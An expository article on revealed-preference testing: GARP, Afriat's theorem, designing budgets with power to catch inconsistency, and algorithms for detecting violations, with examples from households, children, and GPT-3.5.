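# Revealed-preference tests of rational choice in people, animals and language models

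## What a revealed-preference test checks

A revealed-preference test checks whether one fixed set of preferences could have produced all of someone's recorded choices at different sets of prices or from different menus. Economists devised the method for household spending and have since applied it to schoolchildren, laboratory animals and, in the last few years, language models. The tester looks only for choices that contradict one another and needs no view about what the chooser should want.

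Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars a week for fruit. In the first week, apples cost 1 dollar each and oranges cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Neither purchase is unusual by itself, but together they are inconsistent. In each week, the basket she bought in the other week would have cost only 8 dollars. So whichever basket she prefers, in one of the weeks she could have bought it for 2 dollars less than the one she chose. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) describes this kind of contradiction as leaving money on the table, because she could have done better by her own standards with the same budget.

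She could say that her tastes changed between the two weeks, and the test could not rule this out. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, stress that the theory requires the chooser's preference to stay the same across all the observations. A contradiction therefore means that either her choices were inconsistent or her tastes changed, but the tester cannot tell which from the test alone.

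### Bundles, budgets and utility

A bundle is a combination of amounts of goods, such as 2 apples and 4 oranges, written (2, 4). Prices are written as a list of the same length. The cost of bundle x at prices p, written p·x, is the sum of each price times the amount of that good. At prices (1, 2), the bundle above costs (1, 2)·(2, 4) = 2 + 8 = 10. The budget set is all the bundles the chooser can afford at given prices and income. A data set is a finite list of observations, each consisting of prices p_t and the bundle x_t chosen at those prices. Testers usually take the income in observation t to be what the chooser spent, p_t·x_t. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, points out that this assumes the chooser spends all their income, which is sometimes questionable.

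In Echenique's survey, the same notation covers gambles, where each good is money paid in a different state of the world, and saving, where each good is money paid on a different date. Many of the experiments on people use such gambles.

A utility function assigns a number to every bundle, with higher numbers for bundles the chooser likes better. It rationalizes a set of choices if each chosen bundle has the highest utility among the affordable ones, with ties allowed. A function that gives every bundle the same number therefore rationalizes any set of choices, because all the bundles tie. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) adds a further condition to make rationalization testable. The weakest such condition in common use is local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has another arbitrarily close to it that the chooser would like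 better. In most applications this amounts to assuming that more is better.

So if the chooser took x_t when she could afford x_s, then x_t has at least as much utility as x_s. If x_s would have cost strictly less than she spent, then x_t has strictly more utility, because she could have spent the same amount on something slightly better than x_s and still chose x_t.

### Revealed preference and GARP

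These inferences give the method its vocabulary. Bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if x_s was affordable when the chooser took x_t:

p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t

x_t is strictly directly revealed preferred to x_s if x_s cost less than x_t when x_t was chosen. x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if it is directly revealed preferred to x_s, or indirectly through a chain in which x_t is directly revealed preferred to some x_u, x_u to some x_v, and so on down to x_s.

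The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is a ban on circles in these comparisons. Suppose that a single comparison, or a chain of them, puts x_t ahead of x_s. Then x_s must not be strictly directly revealed preferred to x_t anywhere in the record. In symbols, whenever x_t is revealed preferred to x_s,

p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s

so the bundle that came out ahead must have cost at least as much as x_s when the chooser bought x_s. The fruit shopper breaks the axiom in the shortest possible way, with a circle of two.

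Longer circles are harder to see. In this invented record, someone spends 5 dollars a week on three goods. The table shows what each of the three bundles would have cost in each week.

| Week, prices and purchase | Cost of (2, 1, 0) | Cost of (0, 2, 1) | Cost of (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: prices (2, 1, 2), buys (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Week 2: prices (2, 2, 1), buys (0, 2, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
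| Week 3: prices (1, 2, 2), buys (1, 0, 2) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

No two of the buyer's weekly choices contradict each other. In week 1 the buyer chose (2, 1, 0) over (0, 2, 1), which was cheaper. In week 2 the buyer chose (0, 2, 1) but could not afford (2, 1, 0), so this choice does not show a preference between them. The same holds for every other pair of weeks. Together, though, the choices form a cycle: (2, 1, 0) is preferred to (0, 2, 1), (0, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 2), and (1, 0, 2) to (2, 1, 0). No assignment of utilities can fit this cycle, because each bundle would need a higher utility than itself. A tester who compared only two choices at a time would miss the inconsistency.

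### Afriat's theorem

A maximizer satisfies GARP, because a circle with a strict link in it would make some bundle's utility higher than itself. The converse is more surprising and is part of Afriat's theorem, which Afriat (1964) introduced in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that the *International Economic Review* published in 1967. In its modern form, the theorem is that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes it. A continuous function has no jumps, and an increasing one assigns higher utility to more of the goods. Concave means that the utility of a mix of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mix. This captures the idea that extra units add less and less.

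Between the axiom and the utility function stands a set of inequalities. The choices satisfy GARP exactly when one can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each observation such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle chosen in observation t, and λ_t is the utility of one more dollar in that observation. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is the extra amount that x_s would have cost at the prices of observation t. The inequality therefore means that the utility of x_s is at most the utility of x_t plus the utility value of that extra money. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain why in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. With diminishing returns, moving from x_t to x_s raises utility by no more than it would if each good kept adding utility at the same rate as at x_t. For a utility maximizer,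 that rate is λ_t times the good's price.

No such numbers exist for the fruit shopper. Each time, the other basket would have cost 2 dollars less than the one she bought, so the inequalities become u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Polisson and Renou give an example of a record that passes the test. A consumer buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Polisson and Renou find utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 for these bundles, with λs of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. One of the six inequalities limits the utility of (4, 1) relative to that of (2, 2). At the second set of prices, (4, 1) would have cost 10 dollars, 2 more than the consumer spent. Multiplying those 2 dollars by the second λ, 1/4, gives 1/2. Adding this to the utility of (2, 2), also 1/2, gives a limit of 1,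 and the utility of (4, 1) is 3/4, which is within it.

One can construct a complete utility function from these numbers. Each observation contributes a formula, u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), and the utility of any bundle x is the lowest value that the formulas give. For a bundle of a units of one good and b of the other, the three formulas are (a + 2b)/8, (a + b − 3)/2 and (2a + b − 5)/2. At the second purchase the consumer had 8 dollars and both goods cost 2, so a + b could not exceed 4. The middle formula therefore gives at most 1/2 for any affordable bundle, and utility cannot be higher than that. The bundle the consumer bought, (2, 2), has a utility of exactly 1/2, so no affordable bundle was better. The same reasoning works for the other two purchases and for any data for which the inequalities have a solution.

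Many other utility functions fit the same purchases. For example, if we set the utility of (4, 1) to 1/2 as well and keep the λs, all the inequalities still hold, but the consumer is indifferent between the first two purchases instead of preferring the first. A finite record of purchases therefore narrows down the consumer's preferences but doesn't determine them uniquely.

This freedom also explains why a test can assume concavity without ruling out any more behaviour. A drinker who wants as much as possible of one drink, no matter which, and pours any other away will buy only the cheaper one. So will somebody who treats the two drinks as interchangeable and counts bottles. Only the second man's tastes are concave, but with straight-line budgets the two make the same purchases, so the tester can always attribute concave tastes to the chooser. Polisson and Renou recall Samuelson's remark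 of 1950 that the regions where tastes have the wrong curvature are "shrouded in eternal darkness" for anyone who watches market behaviour.

### Why "if and only if" matters

Once a set of choices satisfies GARP, no further test of the same data can reject the chooser as a utility maximizer, because some utility function accounts for every choice. A condition that is necessary but not sufficient for utility maximization gives no such guarantee. Choices that pass it may still fail another condition, as the three-good buyer's do above when the tester moves from pairs to chains. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, bases a proposal for evaluating language models on GARP's guarantee. The test also needs no answer key, since it uses only the prices and the model's own responses.

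Passing GARP shows only that the choices already made are consistent with maximizing some utility function, and the next choice may be inconsistent with them. Testing whether a chooser maximizes expected utility, a more specific theory of behaviour towards gambles, requires conditions beyond GARP. Echenique's survey is largely about those conditions.

### Where the axioms came from

The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed describing rational choice by what an observer can see, without appeal to utility. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, if one option is directly revealed preferred to another, the second cannot also be directly revealed preferred to the first. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, extends this rule to chains of comparisons of any length. GARP also covers chains, but it allows for indifference by forbidding only cycles in which at least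 one comparison is strict.

The last difference shows up when someone buys 4 apples one week and 4 pears the next, with all fruit at 1 dollar both times. Each bundle was affordable when the other was chosen, so the choices violate the strong axiom but satisfy GARP. The obvious explanation is that the person does not care which fruit it is. Definitions vary, and Echenique's version of the weak axiom also requires one strict comparison for a violation. In practice, the choice among the three axioms may not matter much. *GARP for Kids*, an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry on schoolchildren and undergraduates, reports the same conclusions under any of them.

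Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed one can observe a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data. Afriat started from a finite list of purchases, which a household survey or an experiment can provide, and this made it possible to test the theory on a particular person. He called his condition cyclical consistency. Hal Varian gave it its present name in 1982, when he also provided a complete proof of the theorem and a fast way to check the condition by computer.

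### Choosing as if

If a consumer's choices pass the test, the theorem lets us say, in Echenique's wording, that the consumer chooses "as if" maximizing a utility function. This describes the recorded choices and doesn't imply that the consumer has such a function in mind or computes anything. Quite different processes can produce choices that pass. A person who always spends the whole budget on juice satisfies GARP whether she loves juice or has stopped paying attention. When Harbaugh and colleagues tried out their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, most picked bundles at the extreme ends of the menus, and explained afterwards that they did so because they knew it would keep their choices consistent with GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they preferred, and the experimenters turned to undergraduates for their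 adult comparison.

Crawford and Pless think the as-if reading is too weak. In a year of barcode-level purchases by 1,664 Danish households, they found that people who reported stress or worry made more consistent purchases than others in similar material circumstances. They argue that if the inconsistencies were only an artefact of the data, they would not correlate with how people feel, so the theory must be capturing something real about behaviour. That seems right, since a score that varies with worry probably reflects something about the household, perhaps how closely it attends to prices. But attending to prices doesn't require a utility function in the head, and the correlation fits the as-if reading about as well as a stronger one.

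Passing the test also doesn't show whether the goal is a good one. Andrews points out that a language model can be perfectly coherent and pursue a terrible objective, so he offers the test as a complement to other evaluations.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. A careful shopper who slips once in fifty purchases fails, and somebody who picks at random very likely fails too. Researchers have proposed several graded scores to separate the two. The best known is the critical cost efficiency index, but the scores do not always agree.

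## Designing choices that an inconsistent agent would fail

Someone with no settled preferences can pass a GARP test if the budgets offer few chances to make contradictory choices. Suppose a shopper's second budget lets her buy everything the first did and more. As long as she spends all her money, nothing she buys the second time can contradict her first purchase, because she could not have afforded it then. A test's power is the probability that a random chooser fails it. It depends mostly on how many budgets there are and where they cross.

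### Why budget lines must cross

If the fruit shopper has twice as much money as before, 20 dollars, then at prices (1, 2) she can buy any bundle on the line from (20, 0) to (0, 10). At prices (2, 1), the line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 20). The two lines cross where she buys 6⅔ units of each good. On the first line, any bundle with less than 6⅔ units of good A would cost under 20 dollars at the second prices, so it lies inside the second budget. Since A can range from 0 to 20, these bundles make up a third of the line. On the second line, the bundles with less than 6⅔ units of good B lie inside the first budget, and they also make up a third of the line.

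A violation needs both choices to lie on these inner thirds. Buying (4, 8) and then (8, 4), which is double her original baskets, is a violation for the same reason as before. Buying (4, 8) and then (4, 12) is consistent because the second bundle would have cost 28 dollars at the first prices, more than she had to spend. We can infer only that she prefers (4, 12) to (4, 8). If a chooser picks a point on each line uniformly at random, she lands on the inner third with probability 1/3 each time, so she fails the test with probability 1/9 and looks rational with probability 8/9.

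Adding budgets quickly raises the random chooser's failure rate. A third budget with prices (1, 1) and an income of 13⅓ dollars passes through the same crossing point. We can order the three budgets from the one where A is cheapest relative to B to the one where it is most expensive, and call a purchase "low" if it has less than 6⅔ units of A and "high" if it has more. The chooser violates GARP whenever she buys low on one budget and high on a later one, so to pass she must keep buying low once she has started. The chances of buying low at random are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The four patterns that pass are high-high-high, high-high-low, high-low-low and low-low-low, with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. These add up to 2/3, so the random chooser now fails one time in three. With two further budgets through the same point, at prices (1, 3) and (3, 1), the same calculation gives a failure rate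 of 7/12, or about 58%.

A test can also be more demanding if the budget lines cross near the bundles that people actually want. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, illustrate this with pairs of budgets for dividing money between oneself and another person. A violation is impossible if the lines never cross, and very unlikely if they only meet at a corner. If nearly everyone chooses near the ends, lines that cross in the middle reveal little, and a crossing closer to where the choices cluster can be a more demanding test.

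### Which goods, and how many

Even a young child knows what she is choosing when the goods are food, but subjects can store food or may have just eaten. Harbaugh and colleagues used potato chips and juice because people usually consume them soon after getting them, which limits the influence of other food at home. The economist Reinhard Sippel went further in 1997 and had his subjects consume all the goods during the experiment. Food is also more likely than money to violate the assumption that more is better, since someone may prefer four boxes of juice to five.

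An experiment that uses money still needs two goods, which can be money for the subject and money for somebody else. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) uses this task, in which one person divides money with another who has no say, because it has two clearly defined goods. But some people have very simple preferences in this task. In an earlier giving experiment that Andreoni and colleagues reanalyse, 28% of the subjects always kept everything. Such a person satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, so the tester learns nothing new about her by adding more budgets.

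Gambles avoid some of these problems. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2010), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had Dutch adults divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. The task needs no outside knowledge, and any attitude to risk is acceptable. Choices were also more spread out in the gambling experiment that Andreoni and colleagues examine than in the giving experiment, where more people chose the same few points. Subjects could instead choose between money now and money later, but their answers may then partly reflect whether they trust the experimenter to pay them in a month.

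A tester who wants to compare different kinds of goods should keep everything else the same. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 tasks, the model had 100 points to spend on two goods. The goods were payoffs in two states of the world, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and another subject, or meat and tomatoes.

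Most of these designs use two goods, partly because an experimenter can then draw the budget on a screen. Two goods also make checking easier. As Andreoni and colleagues note, every set of two-good choices that violates GARP contains a pair that contradict each other directly, so a cycle like that of the three-good buyer in the previous section cannot occur on its own. More goods come closer to real shopping but take more effort. Sippel's subjects had 20 to 30 minutes for ten budgets over eight goods, while subjects in the study by Harbaugh and colleagues completed 11 menus of chips and juice in about nine minutes.

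The number of budgets has ranged from five, in an experiment with six varieties of orange juice, to 50, in an earlier laboratory study of gambles by Choi and colleagues. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina used 41 budgets, which form 820 pairs. The price of keeping a dollar ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the price of giving one, and all subjects faced the same list in random order. Choi and colleagues instead had the computer draw 25 random budget lines for each person. Every line met at least one axis at 50 points or more, and none met an axis beyond 100. Random lines protect against a badly placed list, but no two people take quite the same test. A common list lets the tester compare subjects budget by budget, which one of the power measures below requires.

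### Lines, menus and the wording of prices

On a continuous budget line, a subject can choose any affordable mixture. Choi and colleagues displayed the line on a screen and had subjects click on a point. The program accepted only points on the line, so nobody could overspend or leave money unused. The pointer started each round at a random place on the line. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina had subjects type in amounts, with a calculator to show what each person would get. People like round numbers. In the giving experiment, over 85% of choices had both amounts divisible by 10, and rounding alone can make choices based on a consistent plan look slightly inconsistent.

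Harbaugh and colleagues wanted to test seven-year-olds, many of whom could not do the arithmetic for a budget line. The researchers therefore offered short menus of three to seven bundles and asked the children to circle the bundle they liked best. Each menu listed every combination of whole bags and boxes on one budget line.

Tests with finite menus need a stronger assumption about preferences. Suppose a child takes (3, 2) from a menu that also offers (2, 4), and (2, 3) from a menu that also offers (4, 2). Neither chosen bundle was on the other menu. But (2, 4) is (2, 3) with one more unit of the second good, and the child passed it over for (3, 2). If more of either good is always strictly better, she must like (3, 2) more than (2, 3). The same argument with (4, 2) shows that she must like (2, 3) more than (3, 2), a contradiction. If extra units might leave her indifferent, she could like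 all four bundles equally, and her choices would be consistent. Local non-satiation, the weaker condition from the previous section, isn't enough, because the slightly better bundle it guarantees may not be on the menu.

A menu can also be too coarse. In the two-budget example, a violation requires a choice from the inner third of each line, so the test has no power if the menu lists no bundles there. Menus remove arithmetic mistakes, which helps a tester measure preferences but prevents her from seeing how well somebody handles prices.

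The wording of prices can also affect consistency scores. An experimenter can tell subjects that 1 point buys half a unit, or that a unit costs 2 points. The budget is the same, but the first wording calls for multiplication and the second for division. Chen and colleagues used the first as their standard because many experiments on people had done so. GPT-3.5 became less consistent when they tried the second. It seems wise to run both, because a score that changes with the wording partly measures how the chooser handles the format.

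### Real payoffs and the random draw

Hypothetical choices cost little to run, and they let an experimenter ask about sums she could never pay. For a language model they may be the only practical option. People, though, may answer carelessly because they lose nothing by it. Harbaugh and colleagues therefore showed the children enough chips and juice to make their promise believable, and Choi and colleagues paid a quarter of a euro per point. Real payoffs don't guarantee that subjects care mainly about the goods. The economists who picked corner bundles, for example, did so to avoid embarrassment.

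Giving subjects what they choose from every menu would create a different problem, because what they already have affects what they want next. A child who has won three bags of chips may prefer juice from the next menu, so her choices could look inconsistent even though her tastes haven't changed. The usual solution is to collect all the choices and then give the subject her pick from one menu, drawn at random. Any choice might be the one that counts, so she has a reason to take each seriously, and she never accumulates goods from several. She also makes all the choices in one sitting, which leaves less time for her tastes to change.

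With 11 menus, the expected utility of a subject's answers is

(1/11)·[u(x_1) + u(x_2) + … + u(x_11)]

where x_1 is her choice from the first menu, and so on. Each term depends on one menu only, so she does best by choosing her favourite bundle from each. The argument assumes that what she wants from one menu does not depend on what she would have received had the draw picked another. Harbaugh and colleagues call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who treats each page as if it were the only one satisfies it too. But a subject might bet on one account in half the rounds and on the other in the rest because she likes the session as a whole to be balanced. Her answers would then be parts of a single plan, and the tester would be wrong to read them as her favourite bundles from separate budgets.

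Experimenters have varied the procedure. Harbaugh and colleagues let the children revise their answers once before the draw and again after it, when only one menu still mattered. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina paid subjects for two randomly chosen decisions. They also had every subject choose how to divide the money, and only afterwards drew which member of each pair would be the divider. Otherwise subjects might have adjusted what they gave based on what they expected to receive.

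### Measuring power

Once the budgets are fixed, a tester can estimate their power by simulation. The standard method comes from the economist Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 used Gary Becker's idea of a consumer who picks at random from the budget line. A computer draws a point uniformly from each line, checks the resulting choices for GARP violations, and repeats this thousands of times. The Bronars power is the share of simulated choosers who violate GARP, which is the 1/9 calculated above for the two-budget example.

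Andreoni and colleagues report a Bronars power of 75% for the giving experiment, which had eight budgets, and 91% for the gambling experiment, which had more budgets. Power was 100% for both Choi and colleagues' 25 random budget lines and Engle-Warnick and Mishagina's 41 budgets. Power can't distinguish between designs that all reach 100%, so comparing scores is more useful. On the critical cost efficiency index, where 1 means full consistency, Choi and colleagues' simulated choosers averaged 0.659 and their real subjects averaged 0.881.

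Bronars power is based on uniform random choice from each budget line, but hardly anyone chooses this way. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that power always depends on which kind of irrational behaviour the tester has in mind, and that none of the many kinds is an obvious benchmark. If people rarely choose near the points where budget lines cross, a design can have high Bronars power and still miss most of the inconsistencies they might show.

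The bootstrap version addresses this by using the subjects' own choices. For each budget, the computer draws a bundle that some subject chose there, and it combines the draws into an artificial subject. Suppose two people face the two budgets from the example. One likes B and buys (4, 8) and then (4, 12). The other likes A and buys (12, 4) and then (8, 4). Both satisfy GARP. One of the four ways to combine a first choice with a second, (4, 8) with (8, 4), violates it, so the bootstrap power is 25%. If both people had mostly bought the cheaper good each time, no combination would fail and the power would be zero. The Bronars power is 1/9 in either case.

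By this measure the two experiments are about equal, at 77% for giving and 75% for gambles. The giving experiment had fewer budgets, but its budget lines crossed close to where people chose.

The bootstrap is also flawed, because it mixes choices from people with different tastes. An artificial subject who keeps everything on one budget and splits equally on the next may not resemble any real person. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also tried drawing mainly from subjects whose other choices were similar. As they required closer similarity, the estimated power of the giving experiment fell from 73% to 15%. There is no agreed standard for how similar the subjects should be, and at the strictest extreme the method just returns the violation rate in the original data. I would not put much weight on any one of these figures.

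Two other methods measure how close a particular subject came to failing. One measures how much random noise must be added to her choices before 5% of the noisy copies violate GARP. The other, the Afriat power index, is the factor by which her budgets would have to be multiplied, when comparing bundles, for a violation to appear. When the buyer of (4, 8) and (4, 12) chose the first bundle, she had 20 dollars and the second would have cost 28, so her index is 28/20 = 1.4. A value near 1 means that she passed a demanding test. Of the subjects in the giving experiment who had no violations, 71% had an index of 1.

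All of these simulations except the noise method replace the subject's choices completely. A tester may be more interested in somebody who is careless with only a tenth of her money. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2019) models consumers who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random. Varying that fraction gives a curve showing the test's power against everything from slightly careless to completely random spending.

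### Predictive success

A high pass rate means little on an easy test, so it makes sense to report the two together. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, do this with a measure that the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

predictive success = r − a

Here r is the share of subjects who pass, and a is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If everybody passes the two-budget test, r is 1 and a is 8/9, so predictive success is only 0.11. If 90% pass the five-budget test, where a is 5/12, predictive success is 0.48. A score of zero means that subjects pass only as often as behaviour picked at random from all the possibilities would, and a negative score means that they pass less often.

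The measure can rank experiments differently from power alone. In the giving experiment 91% of subjects passed, compared with 56% in the gambling experiment. With the Bronars figures for a, predictive success is 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for giving and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for gambles. The theory did better in the giving experiment, even after allowing for its easier test.

Measuring the share of possible behaviour requires weighting the possibilities. If every point on a budget line counts equally, a is 1 minus the Bronars power, so the objection to uniform choice applies here too. Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas.

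### Why household data make a weak test

Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of household purchases, where a high pass rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a household has 20 dollars in the first year and faces prices (1, 2), and the next year it has 22 dollars and faces prices (1.05, 2.04). Everything it could afford before now costs at most 21 dollars, so the new budget contains the old one and no violation is possible. A violation is possible only if the two budget lines cross, which requires at least one price to rise by a larger percentage than income. This is uncommon in annual data, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Researchers also often group goods into broad categories such as food or clothing, which weakens the test further.

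One remedy is to find a place where prices change. In the early 1970s, Raymond Battalio and colleagues arranged with a psychiatric hospital to make large periodic price changes at the commissary where patients bought goods. Another remedy is to estimate choices statistically. In 2003, Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford used household surveys to estimate how purchases at given prices vary with income, and then worked out what consumers would have bought at incomes where the budgets cross. This makes the test much more demanding, but some of the choices it checks are now estimates, so a violation could come from the estimation instead of the consumers.

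## Running the test on a set of choices

Checking a record of choices for GARP violations takes only multiplication, comparison and some bookkeeping. In *Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference in Stata*, Demetry, Hjertstrand and Polisson (2020) describe a four-step version of Varian's procedure that they programmed for Stata, a common statistics package.

1. Calculate what every chosen bundle would have cost at every set of prices.
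2. For each choice, mark which of the other chosen bundles the buyer could have afforded, and mark separately which of them would have cost strictly less than she spent.
3. Add the preferences that follow through chains.
4. Look for two bundles x and y where x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, and y is strictly directly revealed preferred to x. The record violates GARP if there is at least one such pair.

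### Three choices worked by hand

Suppose a buyer has 20 dollars on each of three occasions. She buys (4, 8) at prices (1, 2), then (9, 2) at prices (2, 1), then (10, 10) at prices (1, 1). The first step gives this table:

| Prices and purchase | Cost of (4, 8) | Cost of (9, 2) | Cost of (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2), buys (4, 8) | 20 | 13 | 30 |
| Prices (2, 1), buys (9, 2) | 16 | 20 | 30 |
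| Prices (1, 1), buys (10, 10) | 12 | 11 | 20 |

The second step is to compare each cost with the 20 dollars she spent. On the first occasion she could have had (9, 2) for 13 dollars, so (4, 8) is strictly directly revealed preferred to (9, 2). On the second she could have had (4, 8) for 16 dollars, so (9, 2) is also strictly directly revealed preferred to (4, 8). On the third, both of the other bundles were cheaper than (10, 10), so (10, 10) is strictly directly revealed preferred to both.

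A program stores these results in two tables of ones and zeros, R for "could afford" and P for "cost strictly less". Each row belongs to one occasion and each column to one bundle, in the same order as above:

R = (1 1 0; 1 1 0; 1 1 1)

P = (0 1 0; 1 0 0; 1 1 0)

The third step adds nothing here, because R already contains every preference implied by a chain. The fourth step shows that (4, 8) and (9, 2) are each strictly preferred to the other, so the record fails. The third purchase, (10, 10), does not contribute to the failure. It would have cost 30 dollars on the other two occasions, more than was spent, so neither of the other bundles is revealed preferred to it and it cannot be part of a cycle.

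### Finding longer cycles

The third step matters for a different buyer, who buys one unit of one of three goods each time. She buys good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). She always spends 2 dollars, and because she buys single units, the price lists serve as the cost table.

| Purchase | Cost of one unit of good 1 | Cost of one unit of good 2 | Cost of one unit of good 3 |
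|---|---|---|---|
| Buys good 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Buys good 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Buys good 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No two of her choices conflict, but the three form a cycle, as in the three-good record in the first section. She strictly prefers good 1 to good 2, good 2 to good 3, and good 3 to good 1.

Warshall's algorithm, from 1962, finds the chains by using each choice in turn as a middle link. If a is preferred to the middle link, and the middle link is preferred to b, the algorithm marks a as preferred to b. With good 1 as the middle link, it adds that good 3 is preferred to good 2. With good 2, it adds that good 1 is preferred to good 3, and with good 3, that good 2 is preferred to good 1. This last preference contradicts the buyer's first choice, when she took good 1 although good 2 was cheaper. The program must check all pairs with one middle link before moving to the next, or a single pass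 can miss long chains.

With n choices, there are about n² pairs to check for each stepping stone, so the time grows with the cube of n. Fifty choices require about 125,000 checks, which a computer does almost instantly, but 10,000 choices require about a trillion. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, give a method whose time grows only with the square of n. It uses a graph with an arrow from each choice to every other chosen bundle that was affordable at the time. The method sorts the choices into groups within which arrows lead from any choice to any other, directly or through other choices. Every cycle lies inside one group, and every arrow inside a group belongs to some cycle, so the record violates GARP exactly when an arrow inside a group stands for a strict preference. The faster method is mainly useful for very long records,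 or for power simulations that repeat the check thousands of times.

### Why two goods never need chains

Rose proved in 1958 that if a set of choices among bundles of two goods violates the strong axiom, some pair of those choices violates the weak one. Banerjee and Murphy (2006) used the corresponding result for GARP to build a shorter test in *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice*.

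Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, trace the result to a property of the prices. They divide each price list by the amount spent, so that every chosen bundle costs 1 at its own prices, and order any three observations by the price of good 1. Some weighted average of the two outer price lists has the same price for good 1 as the middle list. The middle list and this average can then differ only in the price of good 2, so the middle list's prices are either both at least as high as the average's or both no higher.

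Now suppose the three choices form a strict cycle. We can label the bundle bought at the middle prices a, and the other two b and c, so that a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

If the middle prices are nowhere above the average, c costs no more at the middle prices than at the average. It costs 1 at its own prices and less than 1 at b's prices, because the buyer chose b over c, so it costs at most 1 at the average. The buyer could therefore have afforded c when she took a, which contradicts her strict preference for c over a.

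If no middle price is below the corresponding average, the conflict is between b and c. The buyer passed over b for a at the middle prices, so b costs less than 1 at those prices. It therefore costs less than 1 at the average prices too. Since b costs exactly 1 at its own prices, it must cost less than 1 at c's. The buyer therefore passed over b for c, which contradicts her preference for b over c. In both cases, two of the three choices are enough to produce a conflict.

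The argument fails for the three-good buyer because each of her price lists has the highest price for one good and the lowest for another. At the first prices, for example, good 3 is at its most expensive and good 2 at its cheapest, so no average of the other two lists can be above or below that list for all three goods. Cherchye and colleagues prove that data passing every pairwise check of the weak axiom can fail a check of longer chains only if some three observations have prices that do not meet the averaging condition in this way. Because the condition involves only prices and incomes, a tester can check it before anyone chooses.

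In practice such cycles seem to be rare. Demetry and Hjertstrand (2023), in *Consistent subsets*, report that in many data sets with more than two goods, the violations almost always show up in pairs of choices as well. But the third step takes so little time for an ordinary record that there is no good reason to skip it.

### Choices from short menus

When subjects choose from a short menu, a cost table can show preferences that they never revealed. Suppose a menu offers (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), the only whole-unit bundles that cost exactly 12 dollars at prices (2, 3). The bundle (1, 3) would have cost 11 dollars, so the cost table would mark any choice from this menu as strictly preferred to it. But (1, 3) was not on the menu, and none of the three options has at least as much of both goods as (1, 3), so the choice does not directly reveal a preference over it.

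Harbaugh and colleagues restate GARP to deal with this. A chosen bundle x is directly revealed preferred to another bundle y if the menu offered y, or if it offered a bundle with at least as much of every good as y and more of at least one. In the second case, the preference is strict. Only the first two steps of the procedure change, because the tester compares quantities instead of costs.

In the example from the previous section, a child picked (3, 2) over (2, 4), and (2, 3) over (4, 2). Under the restated axiom, each chosen bundle is strictly preferred to the other, so the choices fail the test.

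If the tester did not assume that more of any good is strictly better, they could record only weak preferences, and no set of menu choices could fail the test. The same issue arises in a variation that Chen and colleagues ran, in which GPT-3.5 picked one of 11 points on each budget line.

### Rounding, unspent money and ties

Rounding can produce a violation. Suppose someone always wants equal amounts of two goods and has 20 dollars to spend, first at prices (1, 2) and then at prices (2, 1). Both times she would like 6⅔ units of each, but she can buy only whole units, so she takes (6, 7) the first time and (7, 6) the second. Each bundle would have cost 19 dollars when she spent 20 on the other, so she violates GARP. If she had rounded to (8, 6) and (6, 8), which also cost 20 dollars, she would have passed.

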